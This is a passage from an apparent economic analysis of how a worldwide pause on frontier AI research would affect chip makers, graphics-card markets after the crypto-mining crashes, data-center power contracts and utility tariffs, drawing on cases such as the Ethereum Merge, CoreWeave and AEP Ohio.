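Nvidia recovered almost immediately from the loss of sales of its H20 chip. Its other products brought in $39.5 billion in the quarter of the ban, and it forecast $45 billion for the next quarter without any H20 sales, a 14 percent rise that was enough to replace the lost H20 sales. Nvidia announced revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026. Licensed sales to China made up only 2 percent of that revenue.

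Spending further up the supply chain did not fall either. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies grew by 63 percent in the three months before its November 2025 earnings call. In October 2025, TSMC raised the lower end of its spending forecast for the year from $38 billion to $40 billion, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. The ban closed a market worth 15 percent of Nvidia's sales, but customers everywhere else were waiting for chips and could buy what the freed production lines made.

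In a worldwide pause that queue would be shorter, because the same rule would bind the other buyers. A halt to all frontier research would cut fab orders to about half of their previous path in the first year, according to the earlier calculation. If the remaining demand grew by 14 percent a quarter, it would take more than five quarters to make up the missing half. Growth would probably be slower, since the 2025 growth included the research orders that a pause would forbid.

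The Chinese response would also be harder to repeat during a pause. Cambricon and Huawei expanded because Chinese companies had lost their preferred supplier but could still legally train and run models. A pause that applied everywhere would not create a protected market like that. A government could still subsidize its own chip industry in case the agreement failed, as Beijing has done for security reasons, but it would have to pay for most of the output itself.

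The H20 was designed for a single market and was hard to sell anywhere else. Most accelerators that labs use for training can also run finished models for any customer, so under a cap on training alone they would be easier to sell than the H20 was, though at lower prices. This difference would help capacity survive a pause.

### How much chip makers depend on AI in 2026

Accelerators made up a high-teens percentage of TSMC's $122 billion revenue in 2025. TSMC's broader high-performance computing category, which also includes processors for personal computers and ordinary servers, made up 58 percent that year and had reached 66 percent by the second quarter of 2026.

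If a pause had halved accelerator orders in 2025, TSMC would have lost about 9 percent of its revenue, roughly as much as it lost in 2023. A later pause would cut a larger share. In January 2026 TSMC forecast that from 2024 to 2029 its total revenue would grow by about 25 percent a year and its accelerator revenue by a percentage in the mid-to-high fifties. On these forecasts, accelerators would rise from around 15 percent of revenue in 2024 to nearly half in 2029 and would supply about three fifths of the growth. Halving accelerator orders in 2029 would cost TSMC almost a quarter of its revenue and remove the main reason for building more fabs. In July Wei said that demand had risen above the January forecast.

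Other products would replace some of the AI orders. TSMC already converts 5-nanometer machines to make 3-nanometer chips, and the ordinary processors that AI data centers increasingly need are made with the same advanced processes as accelerators. The market for phones and other consumer devices is weak partly because components have become so expensive. If AI companies bought fewer chips, prices would fall and some of that demand would return, but not fast enough to make up for the lost orders right away. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, TSMC's sales outside high-performance computing fell from about $15 billion to less than $14 billion. Advanced packaging, which joins processors to HBM and was a bottleneck for TSMC's customers in 2026, would have the fewest alternative uses.

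Memory makers are at least as exposed. HBM accounted for more than 40 percent of SK Hynix's sales of working memory (DRAM) at the end of 2024. Data centers of all kinds provided 56 percent of Micron's revenue in the year to August 2025. Wei put one memory maker's gross margin at 86 percent in July 2026, compared with 67.7 percent at TSMC. At that margin, prices could fall a long way before production lost money, but memory prices have had large falls in the past.

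### Plans, deposits and promises

TSMC began 2026 with a capital budget of $52 billion to $56 billion and raised it in July to between $60 billion and $64 billion, about 50 percent more than in 2025. Analysts then raised their estimates of its spending and lowered their forecasts of the cash it would have left over (S&P Global, 2026), and the shares fell. In October TSMC raised its forecast of sales growth for the year to 44 percent but left the budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). The heads of the AI companies had called for a slowdown a month earlier, but with less than three months of the year left, the unchanged budget is weak evidence of whether TSMC took them seriously.

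Some of TSMC's plans for later years have no fixed schedule. In July it promised another $100 billion for Arizona, bringing the total there to $265 billion. Asked when TSMC would spend the money, Wei said that the schedule would depend on the market and on customers' needs, and that he had no firm dates. How fast new fabs in Japan and Germany raise their output also depends on the market. TSMC could therefore slow all of these projects during a pause without breaking a promise.

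TSMC would probably act early. Wei does not take customers' forecasts at face value: "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." TSMC checks the construction of its customers' data centers, including buildings and racks, to make sure its chips will not end up in storage. Chen (2026), in *AI investment doubts rise, but chip demand keeps surging*, described fears in November that delays in construction, power and permits could push back hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. If a pause stopped work on data centers, TSMC would see it well before its customers canceled their orders.

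TSMC and Micron could afford to finish their fabs during a pause of a year or two, but whether they did would depend on what they expected to sell afterward. TSMC held $110 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, enough to cover its 2026 budget for nearly two years with no other income. Micron had less money to spare but was also expanding. In December 2025 it raised its spending plan for the year to August 2026 to about $20 billion, compared with $13.8 billion the year before.

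Customers can influence that decision by paying in advance. During the 2021 shortage, TSMC took several billion dollars in deposits from customers who wanted guaranteed supply, and Micron has accepted prepayments for future deliveries. In November 2026, Nvidia announced agreements with Kinsus, a Taiwanese company, and Samsung Electro-Mechanics to support more production of substrates, the boards that connect a chip to the rest of a computer. Commitments like these move some of the risk from the manufacturer to the buyer. Unlike Nvidia and Broadcom, TSMC does not invest in the companies that buy its customers' chips, so it would not lose such an investment if an AI company failed.

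In the 2023 slump, some customers of GlobalFoundries, an American contract manufacturer, no longer wanted the wafers they had promised to buy, and paid it for the unused capacity instead. Those payments protected the company's income but gave it no reason to install more machines. Advance payments for AI chips would probably have a similar effect in a pause. They would help suppliers finish plants that customers had already paid toward, but suppliers would wait for new orders before building the next fabs, which had no set dates.

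## Graphics cards after the cryptocurrency mining crashes

Cryptocurrency miners bought millions of graphics cards for work that stopped paying in 2018 and again in 2022. The second collapse resembles an AI pause more than the chip slumps did, because a rule change that developers had first announced years earlier ended the work overnight.

### Why miners used graphics cards

Miners' computers guess numbers until one number gives an acceptable result, and the miner who guessed it receives new coins. A Bitcoin guess needs almost no memory, so engineers could build chips that repeat one fixed calculation extremely fast. *Ethereum Emissions* (McDonald, 2021) notes that machines built from these chips can mine only Bitcoin and related coins. They can't do the matrix multiplications that AI requires and have nowhere to store a model.

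Mining Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, depended on memory, so specialized chips had much less of an advantage over graphics cards. Each guess took 64 reads of 128 bytes from a dataset of several gigabytes, according to *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (Xing, 2025). At 8,192 bytes per guess, Nvidia's fastest mining card, which could read 1,493 billion bytes a second, could make at most 182 million guesses a second, and it managed 164 million. Games and AI models also need fast memory, so the cards had other possible buyers when mining ended.

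Those buyers would pay much less. *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns* models the price of a card that miners want as equal to the income they expect from it, so the card loses half its value if the coin does. In practice, the card's price falls no lower than what a gamer will pay. During the 2021 boom, second-hand card prices moved nearly in step with the price of Ethereum, and a card with a list price of $699 sold for up to $2,400, as The Economist's *Crypto-miners are probably to blame for the graphics-chip shortage* reported.

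### The crash of 2018

Ether, Ethereum's currency, fell from about $1,400 in January 2018 to less than $100 in December. Nvidia's sales of products made for mining dropped from $289 million in one quarter to $18 million in the next. Miners had also bought gaming cards in ordinary shops, so nobody knew how much of Nvidia's gaming business depended on mining.

The larger fall came months later, because shops and distributors had to sell their leftover cards before they ordered more. Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to January 2019 was $2.21 billion, 31 percent less than in the previous quarter (PCGamesInsider.biz). Gaming revenue was 45 percent lower than a year earlier. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had expected gamers to buy more once prices came down, but told investors on a call that "the crypto hangover lasted longer than we expected" (Fortune, 2018). Mining doesn't explain the whole fall, since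 NVIDIA (2019) also blamed weaker markets.

Second-hand prices are harder to find for 2018 than for 2022, but new card prices give an idea of the fall. AMD's RX 580, which was popular with miners, launched at about $230. It sold for more than $400 in early 2018 and around $200 by the end of the year, and used ones were cheaper.

According to TechSpot, the unsold cards also led Nvidia to delay its new RTX 2060 while it cleared its stock of the older GTX 1060. Chip makers rarely postponed a new manufacturing process during the slumps, but a seller with a large unsold stock has good reason to postpone its next product. A glut of AI accelerators could delay new ones in the same way.

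### An end date that kept moving

Ethereum's developers had long planned to replace mining with "proof of stake", in which people who deposit coins confirm the transactions. They called the change the Merge and first scheduled it for 2019, according to Tom's Hardware's *Delayed Ethereum 'Merge' Could Impact Graphics Card Market*. To stop miners from carrying on after the change, they had put a "difficulty bomb" in the software, which would make mining slower and slower after a certain date. They postponed the bomb six times, the last time in June 2022 by about 100 days (Beiko, 2022, *Gray Glacier Upgrade Announcement*). Mining ended on September 15, 2022.

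Miners learned to ignore the dates given for the Merge. The Canadian mining company HIVE recalled that for five years the Merge was always "6-12 months out", and that the threat kept competitors away (HIVE Digital Technologies' *HIVE’s Evolution Continues with GPU Cloud Venture*). In August 2021, CoinDesk's *Ethereum Miners Make Multimillion-Dollar Bet on Upgrade Delay* described miners investing because they expected another delay, while the manufacturer Bitmain built more machines specifically for Ethereum. In April 2022, people were still spending thousands of dollars on mining rigs, although the developer Tim Beiko warned that it would be "a bad idea to start mining today" (Locke (2022), in *Some Ethereum leaders are worried people are investing in crypto mining equipment*).

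For most of this time the bet was sensible. Ethereum miners earned $18 billion in 2021, according to K33's *Ethereum miners are not looking forward to the merge* (2022). The consultancy Bitpro estimated that they spent $15 billion on graphics cards over about 18 months (Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze*). At the 2021 rate, mining income would have covered the price of those cards in ten months, before electricity costs. Some of that income came from older cards, so new ones would have taken longer to earn back their price, but a miner who expected the Merge to be delayed by a year could still make a profit.

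McDonald estimates that Ethereum's electricity use peaked on May 13, 2022, only four months before mining ended. The decline that followed may have owed more to the falling price of ether than to the approaching end date. Repeated talk of an AI pause might also do little to discourage purchases that pay for themselves quickly. It would matter more to the owner of a planned fab, who has to wait years for any income.

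Miners became wary of equipment with no second use. In February 2021 Nvidia introduced the CMP line, cards without display outputs that were useless for games. The mining company Hut 8 placed one order that met 60 percent of Nvidia's sales target for the first quarter, according to CoinDesk. Figures collected by Xing show that quarterly CMP revenue rose from $155 million to $266 million, then fell to $105 million and, by January 2022, to $24 million. Sales had fallen 91 percent from their peak while Ethereum mining as a whole was still growing. China's ban on mining in mid-2021 probably contributed, but miners could also resell a gaming card later, and few people would want a used CMP.

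### Nvidia's two recoveries

NVIDIA (2022) warned in August, five weeks before the Merge, that its quarterly revenue would be $6.7 billion instead of the $8.1 billion it had forecast. Gaming revenue had fallen 44 percent in three months. Nvidia set aside about $1.3 billion, mostly for unsold stock, and its gross margin dropped from 67.1 to 45.9 percent (NVIDIA). By then ether had lost more than half its value since the spring, and consumers were spending less after the pandemic. Nvidia said it couldn't tell how much of the drop in gaming revenue came from the decline in mining.

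| | 2018 crash | 2022 crash |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's quarterly revenue, peak to low | $3.21 billion to $2.21 billion (−31%) | $8.29 billion to $5.93 billion (−28%) |
| Gaming revenue, peak to low | −47% | −57% |
| Main charges for unsold stock | $57 million, then about $130 million | about $1.3 billion |
| Total revenue passed its old peak | Quarter to July 2020 | Quarter to July 2023 |
| Gaming revenue passed its old peak | Quarter to October 2020 | Quarter to April 2025 |

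Zacks reported the $57 million charge, and GamesBeat reported the $1.805 billion peak in gaming revenue from which the 47 percent fall is measured. After the first crash, Nvidia's revenue had nearly returned to its old level by January 2020, at $3.11 billion (NVIDIA (2020)).

Nvidia's total revenue recovered 15 months after its 2022 peak, while its gaming revenue took three years. Total revenue recovered faster because of AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT about ten weeks after the Merge, and orders for data-center chips soon far exceeded what miners had ever spent. The slump would have lasted much longer if Nvidia had depended on gamers, and an AI pause would weaken the data-center market that ended the slump.

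### Where the cards went

About 20 million graphics cards were mining just before the Merge, according to Gregable's *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* (2022). McDonald's figures support this. The network drew 3.3 gigawatts at its peak in May, and a typical card drew about 145 watts, including cooling and grid losses, which implies around 23 million cards.

Miners first moved their graphics cards to other coins. Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues (2023) measured this shift in *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge*. On the day of the Merge, at least 41 percent of Ethereum's mining power moved to networks that could still be mined with graphics cards, but most of it left within days. About 12 percent remained after five months.

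The newcomers shared a small pool of rewards. On Ethereum Classic, an older branch of the network, mining power roughly tripled (Blockworks' *Ex-ETH Miner Hive Blockchain Eyes Buying Opportunities Post-Merge*). Kiffer and colleagues found that income per unit of work fell by 87.7 percent, to about an eighth of what Ethereum had paid. Most miners could not have covered their electricity at that rate. Gregable puts Ethereum's yearly electricity use at 23 terawatt-hours, which would cost $2.3 billion at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. An eighth of Ethereum miners' income in 2021, the record year, is $2.25 billion. Some who stayed wanted the free heat or hoped the coins would rise in value.

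Industry forecasts had been close. The Block reported that the mining-pool company Luxor expected about 90 percent of the network to have no further use in mining. In *How Will the Ethereum Merge to Proof-of-Stake Impact the GPU Market?*, Harper expected 16 percent of the equipment to move to other coins and small miners to sell or scrap the rest. Nobody counted how many cards went to gamers and how many went to landfill.

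Many owners sold before the Merge. Harper found that average prices for three popular Nvidia cards fell by 60 or 61 percent between August 2021 and August 2022. Prices kept falling in the summer of 2022 even while mining income briefly recovered, which suggests that buyers and sellers were anticipating the Merge. Harper expected prices to fall another 25 percent by the end of the year. But prices in 2021 had been far above list price, so the 60 percent fall roughly returned them to normal. Demand from gamers kept most cards from becoming worthless.

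Only a tiny share of the cards went to AI or rendering (producing images for film and design). HIVE had about 38,000 Nvidia cards, or 0.2 percent of the total, and Hut 8 had installed 180 that it could switch to AI work, according to Blockworks' *Miners Hive Blockchain Technologies, Hut 8 Prep for Ethereum Merge*. HIVE's fleet was unusually suitable because it included professional cards with up to 48 gigabytes of memory. Even so, HIVE added new servers for its cloud business and hoped they would help it reach $15 million in annual revenue (Blockworks), about what its ether mining had earned in a single quarter of 2022.

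### Why they could not train large models

If an average mining card could do 20 trillion low-precision operations a second, a fiftieth of what an H100 can do, 20 million of them had the theoretical computing power of 400,000 H100s. By Barnett's estimate of what frontier training takes, that would be enough for several runs at once.

Memory was the first obstacle. Common training methods store about 16 bytes for each of a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers), so a card with 8 gigabytes can hold this data for a model of only 500 million parameters. A 70-billion-parameter model would need 140 such cards, compared with 14 H100s.

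When a model is split over 140 cards, they must exchange results constantly, but mining cards had very slow links because mining hardly needed them. The CMP 170HX, the fast card in the earlier calculation, can send about 1 gigabyte a second, while an H100 can send 450 to its neighbors. Mining cards were also poorly located for this work. McDonald estimates that most of the network's power came from machines with around six cards and as little other hardware as possible, often in homes and sheds with ordinary internet connections.

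Nvidia deliberately limited the performance of some cards. The CMP 170HX, for example, has the same type of processor as the A100, a leading AI chip of its time, but Nvidia restricted some of its arithmetic. Xing got around part of the restriction by rewriting software to avoid one kind of instruction. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic then ran more than 15 times faster, and language models in some number formats ran more than three times faster. The cards could therefore run small models cheaply. Xing estimates that Nvidia sold 460,000 to 640,000 CMP cards of all types, at most about 3 percent of the cards used for mining.

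AI accelerators have none of these handicaps. They already sit in data centers with fast links and plenty of memory.

### CoreWeave

CoreWeave made the most successful move from mining to AI. Its founders, three commodities traders in New York, mined their first Ethereum with one graphics card in 2016, and their business later became, for a time, the largest Ethereum miner in the United States (Runtime). They founded it as Atlantic Crypto in 2017. After the crash, they renamed it CoreWeave and raised money to buy as many cards as possible from struggling miners, according to *How CoreWeave Went From Crypto Mining to Wall Street’s A.I. Bellwether* (2025). Other companies had already asked to rent its processors because the big cloud companies charged too much.

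CoreWeave knew how to use the cards and could get money from outside the industry, which made it the kind of buyer that Shleifer and Vishny describe as scarce in a fire sale. But the old cards did not make it rich. Its revenue was only $15.8 million in 2022, then rose to $229 million in 2023 and $1.92 billion in 2024 (TheEnergyMag's *CoreWeave Reports $1.9B AI Revenue in IPO with 62% Margin* (2025)). The Block's *CoreWeave previously mined Ethereum, but its post-Merge AI focus now has it* (2025) also dates CoreWeave's change of business to the Merge.

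The growth came from new equipment. CoreWeave buys whole clusters from companies such as Dell and builds or leases data centers for them, as Lockwood describes. Customers typically sign up for four years and pay 15 to 25 percent in advance. By the end of 2024 the company had raised $12.9 billion in debt secured on its assets, according to Fortune (2025). The main things it kept from mining were its staff's experience in running thousands of graphics processors and its contacts among suppliers and investors.

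### Bitcoin sites with new tenants

Bitcoin miners had no chips they could convert for AI, but they had electricity. Tully (2026) reports in *Meet “Captain Keel,” the 37-year-old steering a Bitcoin miner* that Ben Gagnon, then chief mining officer of the Canadian company Bitfarms, decided in late 2023 that its electricity supply was worth more than its mining. The company has since become Keel Infrastructure and is moving into AI data centers.

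Other miners had signed very large contracts by the end of 2025:

| Miner and customer | Length | Total value | Capacity | Value per megawatt per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific and CoreWeave | 12 years | $10.2 billion | 590 MW | $1.4 million |
| Cipher and Amazon | 15 years | $5.5 billion | 300 MW | $1.2 million |
| IREN and Microsoft | 5 years | $9.7 billion | 200 MW | $9.7 million |

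The companies count megawatts in different ways, so the last column is approximate. IREN's contract is worth so much more per megawatt because it includes the processors, for which IREN agreed to pay Dell $5.8 billion. The other two companies provide only buildings, cooling and power. A site without processors therefore earns about an eighth as much per megawatt as a site with new ones.

That is still better than mining. In late 2025, a megawatt of fairly efficient Bitcoin machines brought in about $730,000 a year, and $440,000 of that went to electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. AI tenants usually pay for electricity on top of the rent.

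Conversions of mining sites to AI continued in 2026. In June, the data center developer AiOnX paid $500 million for a large stake in the miner Genesis Digital Assets, whose sites it plans to convert (Amir, 2026, *A top data center provider is spending $500 million*). In July, TeraWulf announced a 20-year, $19 billion lease with Anthropic in Kentucky (Skibell, 2026, *Bitcoin miner bets on AI with $19B deal in Kentucky*). By December, Hut 8, Soluna and MARA were rewriting contracts to free hundreds of megawatts for AI and buying out tenants who still mined, according to *Bitcoin Miners Restructure Power and Evict Rigs for AI* (2026), an AI-written report from Basis Desk. Bitcoin was then at about $56,000, less than half its 2025 peak, so miners had little reason to keep mining.

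An AI data center can reuse little of a mining site except the land and the power connection. Miners often keep their machines in simple, fan-cooled sheds, which cost well under $1 million a megawatt. An AI data center costs around $8 million to $10 million a megawatt because it needs liquid cooling, backup power and fast networks.

| | HIVE's graphics cards | CoreWeave | Converted Bitcoin sites |
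|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Kept, with new servers added | Mostly replaced | Removed |
| Buildings | Kept | Mostly new or leased | Mostly rebuilt |
| Power connections | Kept | Mostly new or leased | Kept, as the main asset |
| Staff and finance | Kept | Kept, with heavy new borrowing | Partly kept, with new loans |

The grid connections were valuable because AI companies wanted power immediately and a new connection can take years. During a long AI pause, owners of idle data centers could also offer grid connections, but they would have to find another industry that wanted power as urgently.

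### What idle accelerators would earn

If a pause moved accelerators from frontier research to serving customers, the main effect would be on price. By the earlier estimate, frontier research and training used less than 30 percent of the world's AI compute. If all of it moved to customers at once, the supply available to them would grow by at most 43 percent. The price would then depend on how strongly customers respond to cheaper computing:

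| If the price falls by 1%, customers use about | Fall in the price of computing power |
|---|---|
| 2% more | 16% |
| 1% more | 30% |
| 0.5% more | 51% |

Even the worst of these is much milder than the 88 percent fall in miners' income. That income fell so far because Ethereum had been far larger than all the other coins its miners could switch to, whereas customers already use most AI compute. New chips on order when the pause began would lower prices further, and growing demand would raise them.

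Owners would keep their accelerators running through almost any fall in rental prices, even if the rent no longer repaid the loans that bought them. An H100 and its cooling use about 1.4 kilowatts, which costs 10 cents an hour at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. An H100 rented for around $2 an hour in 2025, so an owner could accept a 90 percent cut and still cover the electricity. Lower prices would instead reduce orders for new chips.

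Scientists could pay for only a few of the many accelerators they could use. Aurora, a US government supercomputer with more than 60,000 graphics processors, cost about $500 million, roughly what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every ten days in the first half of 2026. Newer chips are also less suitable for some scientific work. Many physical simulations need 64-bit arithmetic, and an H100 can do 34 trillion 64-bit operations a second. The later Blackwell Ultra can do little more than 1 trillion, because Nvidia gave up most of that capacity to make room for AI calculations.

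## Power plants and grid connections built for AI

The Bitcoin miners' grid connections kept their value after mining became unprofitable. Power plants and grid connections would probably also outlast everything else AI needs during a pause. A gas plant runs for about 30 years and a transmission line for 50 or more. An owner who built no replacements might lose around 3 percent of this infrastructure a year, compared with 25 percent for chips in the earlier example.

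Electricity also has other buyers. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that the world's data centers would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, roughly double the 485 they used in 2025. AI accounts for about three quarters of that increase, around 390 terawatt-hours. World electricity use has recently grown by around 1,000 terawatt-hours a year, so other customers could absorb five years of AI's projected growth in less than six months.

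This doesn't help much in places where data centers cluster, because long-distance power lines take years to build. In central Ohio, data centers used about 0.6 gigawatts in 2024, and the local utility, AEP Ohio, expected them to use 5 gigawatts by 2030. Peak demand from all its customers has been 8 to 10.5 gigawatts in recent years. If those data centers never opened, no other industry in the area could use that much power for a long time.

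### How long new power takes

Noble's *5 year waits and rising costs* puts the wait for a large gas turbine at more than five years, so a plant ordered now would on average start running in 2031. In July, GE Vernova, the largest maker, was already taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Siemens Energy had somewhat shorter waits, of three years or more (Penrod (2026), in *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*).

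The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that large transformers, which change the voltage between power lines and their users, took about two and a half years to arrive in 2025. Waits for grid connections vary more. Dominion, the main utility in northern Virginia, warned in 2024 that the largest data centers might wait up to seven years. In Texas, the utility Oncor had requests from large customers for more than 180 gigawatts in its queue in May 2026, according to LBNL (2026), a US government laboratory. That is about twice the record demand on the whole Texas grid. Most of these projects will never be built, partly because developers apply to several utilities at once and build wherever they can connect first.

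With waits this long, equipment that companies ordered before a pause would keep arriving for years after it began, unless they canceled the orders. Even widespread cancellations might not idle the turbine factories at first. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi had a combined backlog of 220 gigawatts in August, according to figures in *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026). If customers canceled a third of that, the three companies would still have about 147 gigawatts to build, nearly a year and a half of orders at the 2025 rate. Utilities in Asia and the Middle East would move up the queue.

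### Projects that stalled in 2026

Many data centers ran into trouble in 2026 despite very strong demand for computing. Electrical Contractor's *Meeting the moment* cites Bloomberg's April finding that a third to a half of the US data centers planned for the year would probably be late or canceled. Of the 12 to 16 gigawatts planned, only 5 were under construction. The magazine blames the turbine shortage, high building costs and new chips arriving so quickly that developers reconsider their designs.

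Some projects stopped for other reasons. Bloomberg reported in March that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped a planned expansion of their site in Abilene, Texas, after long talks over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Other technology companies were soon discussing a lease there. Local opposition has also stopped many projects. The research group Data Center Watch counted $98 billion worth of projects that opponents had blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025.

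These cases are a poor guide to a pause, because somebody else usually wanted the power. When a developer gives up its place in a queue for power during a boom, the next one moves up, but during a pause the next developer might not need the power either.

### Who pays for a plant that nobody needs

In much of the United States, a regulated utility builds power plants and recovers the cost, plus a profit, through its customers' bills over several decades. If a large customer stops buying power, the regulator can make the remaining customers, the utility's shareholders, or both cover the loss. Other plants belong to merchant generators, which sell power at market prices and cannot bill captive customers for their losses. If demand falls short, their shareholders and lenders lose the money.

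Utilities have already bought too much capacity for data centers. Jaffe (2025), in *Utilities adopt large load tariffs to cope with the costs*, reports that subsidiaries of American Electric Power (AEP) in three states bought 750 megawatts to supply data centers that never came, then tried to sell it on the regional market. A utility can at least sell existing capacity to another buyer, but a half-built plant earns nothing, and finishing it may cost more than the power is worth. RMI's *Planning for uncertain data center demand* describes the reactors that a group of utilities in Washington state abandoned during construction, which cost bondholders more than $2 billion.

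To avoid such losses, utilities now write special tariffs for very large customers. Most of these tariffs include a minimum payment, much like the take-or-pay contracts between AI developers and cloud companies.

### The Ohio tariff

AEP Ohio, another AEP subsidiary, stopped signing agreements with new data centers in central Ohio in March 2023. By 2024, more than 50 customers had inquired about more than 30 gigawatts in total, according to Power Magazine's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio's Landmark Data Center Tariff*. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others proposed rules for restarting connections. AEP Ohio, the state regulator's staff and the state's consumer advocate proposed stricter rules, which the regulator adopted in July 2025 (PUCO, 2025).

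AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* applies to new data centers of 25 megawatts or more. The customer reserves capacity, has up to four years to reach it, and then stays for another eight. A large customer must pay for about 85 percent of what it has reserved, even if it uses no power. The previous minimum was 65 percent, according to the law firm Vorys.

Suppose a company reserves 200 megawatts at $100,000 per megawatt a year, an invented round figure. If its reserved capacity grows as slowly as the tariff allows, its minimum payment rises from about $8 million in the first year to $17 million in the fifth. The minimums total about $184 million over 12 years. If a pause shuts the site down after two years, the company still owes about $165 million.

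Leaving early would not reduce this bill. The company can leave only after nine years, and the exit fee equals three years of minimum payments, the same amount it would pay by staying to the end of the contract. It can ask the utility to transfer up to a quarter of its reserved capacity to another data center, but few would want it during a shutdown. Since the company has to pay anyway, it has little reason to give up the connection, so the tariff could preserve capacity for AI that a company free to leave would abandon. If the pause capped only training, a data center that stayed busy serving customers would use most of its reserved power and owe little or nothing extra.

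A company whose site is not yet connected must reimburse AEP Ohio for the entire cost of building the connection if it cancels the project or delays it by more than 12 months. This protects other customers from paying for a half-built line, but it doesn't ensure that the line will be finished.

The tariff has some weak points. A company without a strong credit rating and plenty of cash must provide security for half of its minimum payments. In the example that is $92 million, so if the company went bankrupt after the shutdown, AEP Ohio could be $73 million short. A pause would also hit many of AEP Ohio's customers at once. Older contracts are exempt from the new terms, and they cover about two thirds of the nearly 18 gigawatts that data centers had signed for by February 2026, according to figures from New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks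 further*. The tariff also covers only the cost of wires. AEP Ohio owns no power plants, so the companies that build plants to supply these data centers need their own contracts.

The tariff also showed how much of the demand had been speculative. Customers were willing to pay for an engineering study for only about 13 of the original 30 gigawatts (Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*, 2026), and they eventually signed contracts for 5.6. Critics say that AEP Ohio's forecasts were inflated from the start, and the dispute has reached the state's supreme court (WOWO's *Data Center Energy Demand Dispute Heads to Ohio Supreme Court*). Either way, if a pause emptied the queues elsewhere, many of the projects it removed would never have been built anyway.

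### Longer contracts in newer tariffs

By the end of March 2026, US utilities had 51 approved tariffs or service rules for very large customers and had proposed another 26, according to NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs* (2026). Utility Dive (2026) reports that tariffs proposed before 2025 required contracts of at least five years on average, and that later ones required at least 12. A 12-year contract would outlast all but the longest pauses, though a five-year one might expire during a long pause.

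Regulators disagree on how strict the terms should be. In September 2026, Texas dropped a plan for a non-refundable connection fee and gave developers more time to start using power (DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). The next month, federal regulators approved stricter rules for Duke Energy in the Carolinas. One of the regulators, David Rosner, said that protections for other customers were inadequate across the country (Howland (2026), in *FERC approves Duke large load transmission rules despite cost-shift concerns*).

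Even a long contract can be much shorter than the life of a power plant. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy is building three gas plants for a Meta data center under a 15-year contract. News From The States notes that this is about half the life of a gas turbine. Opponents worry that households will pay for the other half. They also object that Meta now leases the data center from the investment firm Blue Owl for only four years at a time (Earthjustice's *Consumer Groups Alarmed as Louisiana PSC Declines to Take Up Probe*). An Entergy planner quoted by BIZ Magazine sees no problem, because if Meta left, the new plants could replace old ones that Entergy will need to retire by 2041.

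The planner's argument is reasonable if Meta leaves in 2041. If Meta stopped paying in 2029, though, Entergy would have three new plants and an old fleet that still worked. Closing the old plants early would save some fuel, but Entergy's customers might have to pay for both the old plants and the new ones.

### Reopening closed reactors

Demand from AI is leading owners to reopen some power plants they had closed. Constellation Energy closed the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 2019 because it was losing money. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the reactor's output for 20 years, and Constellation decided to restart it for about $1.6 billion. NextEra closed the Duane Arnold reactor in Iowa in 2020 and plans to reopen it in 2029 under a 25-year contract with Google.

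At that price, the Three Mile Island restart costs about $1,900 per kilowatt of capacity. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost roughly eight times as much per kilowatt. Restarting a plant that has been closed for years can therefore be by far the cheapest way to get a reactor, especially where the skills to build new ones have faded. But many closed reactors can't be restarted because their owners began to dismantle them soon after closing.

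These restarts don't depend entirely on AI. The main customers of a third closed reactor, Palisades in Michigan, are rural electricity cooperatives. If a pause came before the work at Three Mile Island or Duane Arnold was finished, the owners would still have a long-term contract with a company that can afford to pay, and that company could resell the power.

New reactors are easier to postpone. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the US government, recently received the country's first construction permit for a small modular reactor, a type that factories can partly assemble. *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the TVA has not yet decided whether to build it. The permit costs little to hold and does not commit the TVA to building, and a pause would be a good reason to leave it unused.

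### The gas-plant boom of 1999–2004

American companies have built too many power plants before. Between 1999 and 2004 they added roughly 200 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity, equal to about a quarter of the country's generating capacity at the start. Gas was cheap, several states had opened their power markets to competition, and shortages in California in 2000 and 2001 pushed electricity prices very high. Many of the builders were merchant generators that borrowed heavily and expected to sell at those prices.

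The boom collapsed when too many plants opened at once. Wholesale power prices fell in 2001, and the bankruptcy of the energy trader Enron that December scared lenders away from the whole industry. Gas prices then rose. Developers canceled or postponed well over 100 gigawatts of further projects, often saying they would resume within a few years. Some had already taken delivery of turbines, which they put in storage or resold at a discount.

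Even so, additions peaked in 2002 and stayed very high in 2003, because developers and their banks finished most of the plants already well under way. NRG Energy, Mirant and the merchant arm of the California utility PG&E went bankrupt in 2003. Calpine, one of the biggest builders, went bankrupt in December 2005.

Nearly all of the finished plants outlasted their owners, and owners who could wait to sell did much better than those who had to sell when prices were lowest. The Perryville plant in Louisiana depended on a contract with Mirant that ended when Mirant went bankrupt. Entergy bought the 718-megawatt plant in 2005 for $162 million, or about $225 per kilowatt, less than half the cost of building a new one. The same year, TECO Energy gave up the larger Union plant, which it had developed in Arkansas, to the plant's lenders. Entergy bought the Union plant in 2016 for about $480 per kilowatt.

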